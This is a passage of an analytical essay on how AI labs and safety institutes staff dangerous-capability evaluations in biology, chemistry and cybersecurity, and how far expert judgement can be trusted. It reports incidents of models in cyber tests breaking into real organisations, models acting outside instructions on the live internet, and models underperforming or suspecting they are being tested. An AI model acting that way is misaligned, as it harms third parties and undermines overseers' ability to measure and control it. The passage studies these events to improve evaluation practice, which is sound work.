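An occasional adviser helps the engineers for a few hours or days when asked, as the professors who tried out GPT-4 did. An outside contractor builds or runs a whole test and hands over the results, as SecureBio does in biology and Irregular does in cybersecurity. A permanent team member works beside the engineers all year and helps choose what to test.

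| | Occasional adviser | Outside contractor | Permanent team member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to start, since someone has to find and brief them | Days, if the test already exists | Can start while the model is still in training |
| Depth | Narrow expertise, little experience of the model | Well practised at its own tests | Knows the model's history, but has only one speciality |
| Secrecy | Sees a few answers, often from home | Works for rival developers | Sees the most, under the employer's supervision |
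| Influence over release | Sends in a report | Supplies a result that the developer can publish or ignore | Can argue with the people who decide |

Contractors can test a model in little more time than an adviser might take to read the briefing. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm typically returns results in 48 to 72 hours, after running thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison.

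The influence of domain scientists is the hardest part of these collaborations to judge from outside. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* leads the scientists and engineers who test models' biological abilities and train the classifiers that control how models handle biology. Anthropic lists "launch-readiness decisions" among the manager's duties. These may cover only whether the classifiers are ready, but they still give a scientist more say than an adviser who submits a report. Anthropic also tells applicants for its cyber red team that their work will inform decisions at the highest levels of the company. The team is part of the policy organisation, which may make it easier for its members to report bad news about a model.

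### One team in London

The best-documented mixed team is the Chem-Bio team at Britain's AI Security Institute. It includes virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists, generalists, and policy specialists with long experience of chemical and biological issues. The institute wants its virologists to sit with the researchers, help design the tests and explain what the results mean, including how likely the tests are to raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

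In 2026 the AI Security Institute also advertised jobs that exist largely to connect the disciplines. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* must turn "we should probably look into X" into a research plan with milestones, and recommend which projects to stop. The manager also runs technical work with other government bodies, such as the Ministry of Defence and the health security agency, including arrangements for sharing data and using classified computers. Other colleagues communicate the results.

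The AI Security Institute's Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio earns £125,000, runs the software that the team's experiments depend on and helps set the whole team's technical strategy. An engineer who is present when the team chooses its questions can point out early that one of them can't be turned into a test. The institute expects the virologist, the programme manager and the engineering lead each to work with "ambiguous" questions, presumably because vague questions have delayed its work.

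The institute will consider a virologist of any nationality, but the engineering lead must be British, and so must the AI Security Institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*. Although the virologist knows more that could hurt people, the rule is probably stricter for the lead because that job involves access to secure computers, on which the lead has to build up the team's work.

Developers have created similar jobs. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a biologist to join its Frontier Red Team (*Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*) and for an engineer to work on biological risks (*Research Engineer*). It wanted the engineer to have some understanding of molecular biology, bioengineering or bioinformatics. For cybersecurity, it looks for security and engineering skills in one person, which is realistic because many security specialists already write software.

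Anthropic also employs go-betweens, describing both its *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* and its *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* as a "critical bridge" between teams. The evaluations manager works with teams that include marketing, so one person may have to defend a scientist's testing schedule when it conflicts with a launch date.

### Vague questions and empty scores

Experts working without engineers tend to ask a model what they would ask a student, such as how it would approach a problem. A program can't grade the reply, and two experts may disagree about it. When an engineer asks for the right answer, the expert often says that it depends. The engineer can then ask what it depends on and add those conditions to the grading rubric.

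SecureBio designs each test to measure one ability, such as using biological software. According to Cai, it then combines several tests to cover one route of attack and can recombine them if the threat changes. But no single test shows whether someone could get from one stage of the attack to the next.

Engineers make a mistake when they trust a score without reading the answers behind it. In 2023 Anthropic described running a public test of social bias on one of its models and getting a score of zero, which meant no bias. Staff then found that the model wasn't really answering the questions. In a virology test, the same mistake would lead engineers to conclude that a model knows nothing when it is refusing to answer. They would catch this in an afternoon by reading twenty answers with a virologist.

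### Weak prompting

Domain experts can also help engineers get more out of a model. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers who look for software flaws, reran tests on which Meta had reported poor results for language models. They gave the models the tools that a human researcher would use, including a debugger and a way to browse the code, and let them reason at length and make several attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

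The original tests greatly understated what models could do, and it took people who find security flaws for a living to see what was missing. Some of the gain came from allowing models more attempts. Chemistry tests could also understate what models can do, because an engineer who has never planned a synthesis wouldn't know which tools to add.

### Deadlines and access

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. GPT-4's testers had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Greater efficiency can make up for the shorter time when running existing tests, but it doesn't help find abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

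The same report described a second complaint, that testers often examine an earlier version of a model than the one the company releases. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical, but outside experts can't confirm this. A difference could matter in biology if late training changed how readily the model explains a procedure.

Outside experts rarely see inside a model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a report, led by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined, on confidentiality in model evaluations. Evaluators who test a model through its developer's servers hand over their questions in readable form. They could keep the questions secret if they received the model's weights, but Trask's team knew of no outside evaluator who had been given a leading model's weights for that purpose. The team proposes a way to keep both the questions and the model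 confidential, and has run it on a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

A chemist needs the final version of the model with its refusals switched off, and preferably the reasoning it writes before answering. She wouldn't know what to do with the weights. Machine-learning evaluators benefit more from access to the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. One failed team is slight evidence, but most engineers would expect this result.

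OpenAI has since promised four outside evaluators much more access, including to model checkpoints, source code, training data and its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The agreements don't cover judging models' answers about biology or chemistry, so weapons specialists have gained little from them so far.

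### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Unclear responsibility between partners caused harm in 2026. That July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber tests and found six in which a Claude model had misidentified real organisations as part of the exercise and targeted them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to three organisations while working in test environments run by Irregular. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed.

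Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed the mismatch. The test design also contributed. In some runs the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and looked elsewhere, and in one scenario Irregular had unknowingly given its fictional company the name of a real website. A security specialist who worked through each task beforehand might have caught the unreachable targets, though perhaps not the website, which Irregular said was little known.

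Other developers had used the same contractor, Irregular. Meta did not know its model was involved until Irregular told it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its case in September and that Irregular considers all four developers' breaches part of one issue. Irregular traces that issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He also criticised Irregular for not naming anyone responsible for the fixes.

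Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By 31 August it had restarted both its own tests and those run by partners, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so the pause in outside testing lasted less than six weeks. It asked partners to:

- check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed;
- confirm that every task can be solved;
- tell the model what it must not touch;
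- monitor runs as they happen and stop any that go out of bounds.

Checking that a task can be solved is a job for a domain expert, while monitoring is mostly an engineer's job. The pause may also help explain why the British institute didn't test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September.

Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a sensible rule for any developer that hires a tester, because if each relies on the other to check, neither may do it. Contracts could also help. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that they usually cover the particular engagement and not the underlying equipment. If a tester discovers months later that it set something up wrongly, the client should be able to find out whether its own runs were affected. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's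 setup with its customers.

Bringing the work in-house doesn't prevent such accidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own evaluation. The British institute, whose testers are mostly permanent staff, had an incident in which models acted outside their instructions on the live internet. OpenAI says the institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test more realistic. But the institute soon published a report with the models' names, the number of incidents and their times, and it promised an independent review. This was probably easier because the institute had both designed and run the test. Irregular, by contrast, still hadn't given a total count when The Record criticised it.

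### What each side has to learn

Experts need to learn a few habits that laboratory work doesn't teach. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one reply proves little. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Experts also need to write down what would count as a dangerous answer before they see any answers, because a fluent reply can easily shift their standard. Some coding ability helps, and the British institute lists it as an advantage for its virologist role.

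Engineers need to know enough about the subject to notice when a score makes no sense. They should know which steps of a project beginners usually fail at, and show experts the raw answers as well as the average score. They also have to learn discretion, since a list of a model's most accurate answers is more sensitive than most code. The institute treats familiarity with computational biology as optional for its software engineer, which seems reasonable on a team that includes virologists but would be riskier at a company whose only biologists are contractors.

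Both sides aim for something like the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe. An adviser who appears twice a year has little chance to develop it. Written guidance can cover some of the engineering. In July 2026 a network of government institutes from ten countries and blocs completed its first shared advice on evaluation, and the British institute showed members its new Engineering Playbook, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

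### Whether any arrangement works better

Nobody seems to have compared the three arrangements directly. The most encouraging account concerns safeguards rather than dangerous abilities. From May to August 2025, a British team with expertise in AI red-teaming and biosecurity tried to break the protections on OpenAI's prototypes. OpenAI strengthened them, and the team tried again. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a rapid feedback loop, with meetings roughly every week. This is plausible, since weekly meetings allow a dozen or so rounds of correction, compared with one from a single report. But OpenAI was describing its own project and had no team working differently to compare it with.

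A 2005 study by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many good results as the others, but projects that spanned more universities reported fewer and were less well coordinated. Meeting in person reduced both problems somewhat. The results were self-reported, and none of the projects tested AI models. If the pattern holds for AI testing, though, whether a virologist and an engineer work in the same organisation matters more than how their training differs, which favours the permanent team.

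A developer could test this fairly cheaply by taking a model it has already studied closely, withholding the findings, and giving an adviser, a contractor and an in-house team the same week to assess it. The developer would then count how many of the known abilities each found and how many false alarms each raised. It would need to repeat this with several models and several people, because one unusually good chemist could determine the result of a single round.

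For now, the best guess is that a permanent expert should design and interpret the tests, while contractors repeat the most important ones and advisers fill gaps in specialist knowledge. The permanent expert also needs the authority to ask for more time, because otherwise a scientist who finds a problem two days before launch can do little about it.

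## How far expert judgement can be trusted

A permanent expert who can delay a launch is useful only if her judgement is right. Much AI risk assessment works by having qualified people try the model and concluding that the risk is small (or large) if they judge its help to be small (or large). This assumes that another qualified panel would reach much the same judgement, that the tasks the experts tried resemble what an attacker would have to do, that the experts can tell good help from bad, and that risk grows in step with help.

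### Forecasts two hundred times apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the largest survey yet of expert views on AI and bioweapons. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It also asked 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done very well in forecasting tournaments.

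The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The median expert also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, but 0.4% if companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

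The experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most participants expected models to match the top virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The event that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold had therefore happened. Later that year the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial with 153 beginners. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group's median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, and the later question also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion, so this is not a strict comparison. But it does suggest that when experts say an event would make them five times as worried, their answer is a poor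 guide to how worried they will be after it happens.

The estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 respondents put the annual risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, risks of 0.005% and 1% mean 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer could find well-qualified people who hold either view.

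When the same people predicted the trial's results, the virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast was that 30% of beginners would finish the core tasks with only the internet and 40% with AI. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and biosecurity experts fell in between. In the trial, 6.6% finished with only the internet and 5.2% with AI. There were only 17 virologists, so the gaps between groups are uncertain, though the order held in more than three-quarters of the resamplings that Parry and colleagues ran. The virologists may have guessed too high because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

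Experts in one survey underestimated how well models would do on a written test, while experts in the other overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. Neither general alarmism nor complacency explains both mistakes. I think the experts expected models' performance on written tests to match their practical usefulness more closely than it does.

After the results came out, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also became much less spread out. Parry and colleagues read this as growing consensus, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may just have moved towards the group's view.

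The survey's forecasters also don't expect risk to grow in proportion to the help a model gives. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker also needs motive, money and luck. An expert who calls a model's help "large" has therefore said little about the size of the risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends converting test results into explicit risk estimates, partly because this shows which premises experts disagree on.

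### Who agrees to do the work

Biologists who volunteer to question a chatbot about weapons may be more worried than their colleagues. For the 2025 survey, the institute recruited partly from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, and only about eight of the 46 experts were laboratory biologists with no biosecurity expertise. The large majority of biologists must have no such expertise, so the group was not typical of the field.

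There is a little evidence that self-selection affects experts' estimates. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, in an earlier tournament, biorisk experts generally put the chance of a biological catastrophe higher than superforecasters did. The exception was natural pathogens, where superforecasters were slightly higher (1% against 0.85%). This pattern could arise because people who fear engineered pandemics choose to study them, or because studying them reveals real dangers that outsiders miss. Later surveys fit the first explanation less well, since superforecasters agreed with the experts in 2025, and virologists expected more beginners to succeed than biosecurity specialists did.

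Selection could equally produce assessors who worry too little. A biologist who thinks a company's work is reckless may refuse to help it, while one who uses chatbots every day may volunteer because she likes them. Assessors may also have a stake in finding a model safe, because restrictions on a dangerous one can make their own research harder. Anthropic's widely available model Fable blocks most biology research requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some assessors also depend on developers for income.

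No developer seems to have published a comparison between its panel's views and those of the wider field. A developer could easily make one by asking panel members to estimate the risk before they see the model, and putting the same question to a random sample of a microbiology society's members. Until somebody does this, changes in a panel's ratings from one model to the next deserve more trust than the ratings themselves, because an expert who is always alarmed will give the old model a high risk rating too.

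### The physical steps that tests miss

Even an unbiased expert can only judge what the test includes. Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, estimated that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They think a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not.

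Sceptics argue that the tests used in AI risk assessment barely measure two obstacles to causing harm. These are manual skill and infrastructure, because a virology laboratory is expensive to equip and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly argues that knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm.

Ho and Berg only partly agree with the sceptics. Virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to build a bioweapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule out that risk.

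Anthropic answered the same objections that September, without naming Epoch. It cited trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people with only the internet. Anthropic also said it was co-sponsoring a larger study in a real laboratory. This was the right reply, because more written plans could not have answered the objection. The large laboratory trial published in 2026 found no detectable gain on its main measure, which supports the sceptics' view of mid-2025 models.

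Laboratory trials can also mislead, as Ho and Berg had warned. They can overstate uplift because participants are given a fully equipped laboratory, and understate it because real attackers may have more time and determination. Zhang and colleagues, who tested beginners at a desk, raise a different concern. Their results suggest that more people can now obtain rare knowledge, so the pool of possible attackers grows even if each of them still faces the same physical obstacles.

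A test can also underestimate a model that holds back. Anthropic found that even a version of Claude with its safeguards removed occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Its newest models also say they suspect they are being tested more often than earlier ones did.

### Judging a model that outscores the judge

There is good evidence that specialists still catch serious mistakes in models' work, even though models now beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own areas. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports that red teamers found tenfold scaling errors, and yields and doses that the model had guessed. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misdescribed what a real paper had found, which only somebody familiar with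 the literature would notice. Users who didn't know how to challenge the model carried forward errors that other users tended to catch.

Models are also getting better at finding errors. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether someone can spot the mistake in a laboratory procedure, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports 45.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 38.4% for human experts. The experts missed most of the mistakes, but they needed only a bachelor's degree and laboratory experience, so leading specialists might do better. Zhang and colleagues believe the field is nearing the point where even experts can't reliably evaluate models.

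A list of the errors that experts caught doesn't show how many they missed, but a method ecologists use to estimate the number of animals they haven't seen would help. Suppose a chemist finds 20 errors in a set of answers, and a colleague working separately finds 15, including 10 that she also found. He found half of the errors she found, so his 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 30. Together they found 25, so they probably missed about five. If some errors are too subtle for either of them, they missed more than that. A developer could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

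An expert who overlooks errors in a model's answers will overestimate how helpful it is, making the developer too cautious. The more dangerous mistake is to dismiss a sound idea because it is unfamiliar, since the expert will then underestimate the model and the developer won't be cautious enough. This mistake should become more common as models come to know more than the experts judging them.

Evaluators can partly guard against errors in expert judgement. Experts on a panel can correct one another, at least if they rate separately before they talk. Laboratory measurements can replace expert opinion altogether, but only for narrow questions that somebody has already answered by experiment. In one of Anthropic's tests, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of a harmless virus, and Claude had to predict which would assemble properly. Dyno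 already had the measurements, so no expert's opinion affected the score.

Evaluators can also have a model help with the review. If a human expert finds 38.4% of errors, a model finds 45.1%, and they miss errors independently, together they would find about 66%. In practice the figure would be lower, because both miss subtle errors. The expert still has to decide which of the model's objections are right, and a model is poor at checking another model trained in the same way.

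### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

In the Mythos 5.1 system card, expert opinion and test scores point to different conclusions. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The decision was whether the model had crossed a higher threshold, CB-2, which covers new weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

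| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, against a benchmark of 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people; one run in eight beat the best of them at prediction |
| Biologists' ratings of uplift, 0 to 4 | Median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time |
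| Three chemists' ratings | Two comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one 0 |

The top two rows of the table concern known weapons, and the RNA task is an early indicator for new ones. The model's scores looked like an expert's, but Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called the automated tests necessary but not sufficient and relied on the red teamers' reports. The model rarely offered an idea that reviewers considered new, reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it, and proposed plans that ignored the limits it had been given. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist.

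One exercise cast some doubt on that decision. Five PhD biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with someone skilled at using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If a model lets generalists nearly match specialists, it has begun to substitute for expertise. In Anthropic's defence, an ordinary specialist is well below the level of the world's few leading experts, and the specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had missed.

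Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident because the red teamers mostly used an earlier version, which may have shown these weaknesses more strongly. It also restricted access to sensitive biology, as it had for Mythos 5, so less depended on the verdict than the formal threshold implies. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes the same pattern with Mythos 5 and proposes official warning levels below the threshold, based on which obstacles a model reduces.

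An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but objects that too much of it rested on perhaps fewer than ten experts. The objection is strong, because even if 30% of all qualified chemists would have given the model the top score, a panel of three would include none of them about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The reviewers also suspect that the RNA test understated the model's ability. The model's allowance of a million tokens cost about $50, whereas two or three hours of a skilled scientist's time would cost $300 to $750 at the wages they quote. They wanted a third party to check the biological and chemical assessment, as had happened for other risks.

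Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision and asks what result would have changed it. Anthropic should be able to answer that, because both the panel and the company are much harder to sway if they know beforehand which ratings would cross the threshold.

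### Where a working exploit settles the matter

Security specialists also disagree, but they can often settle the matter by running the code. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, and anyone with the software can confirm that a flaw is real. Those flaws were already public, so the model may have read about some of them in training, and finding new flaws would be better evidence of its ability. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security says the model roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results when scanning Firefox, which earlier Claude models had already searched.

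The choice of assessor matters less in cybersecurity, because an exploit can be tested by running it. The result is the same whether the tester is anxious or complacent, and a tester whom the model outscores can still see that the program crashed. The closest equivalent in biology is Dyno's set of unpublished measurements.

The June dispute over Fable 5 showed that finding an exploit doesn't establish how much harm it could do. Failing to find one is even weaker evidence, because a better tester with another week might have succeeded. A single exploit also can't establish whether a model meets Anthropic's higher cyber threshold, which is the ability to run entire operations alone and adapt as defenders respond.
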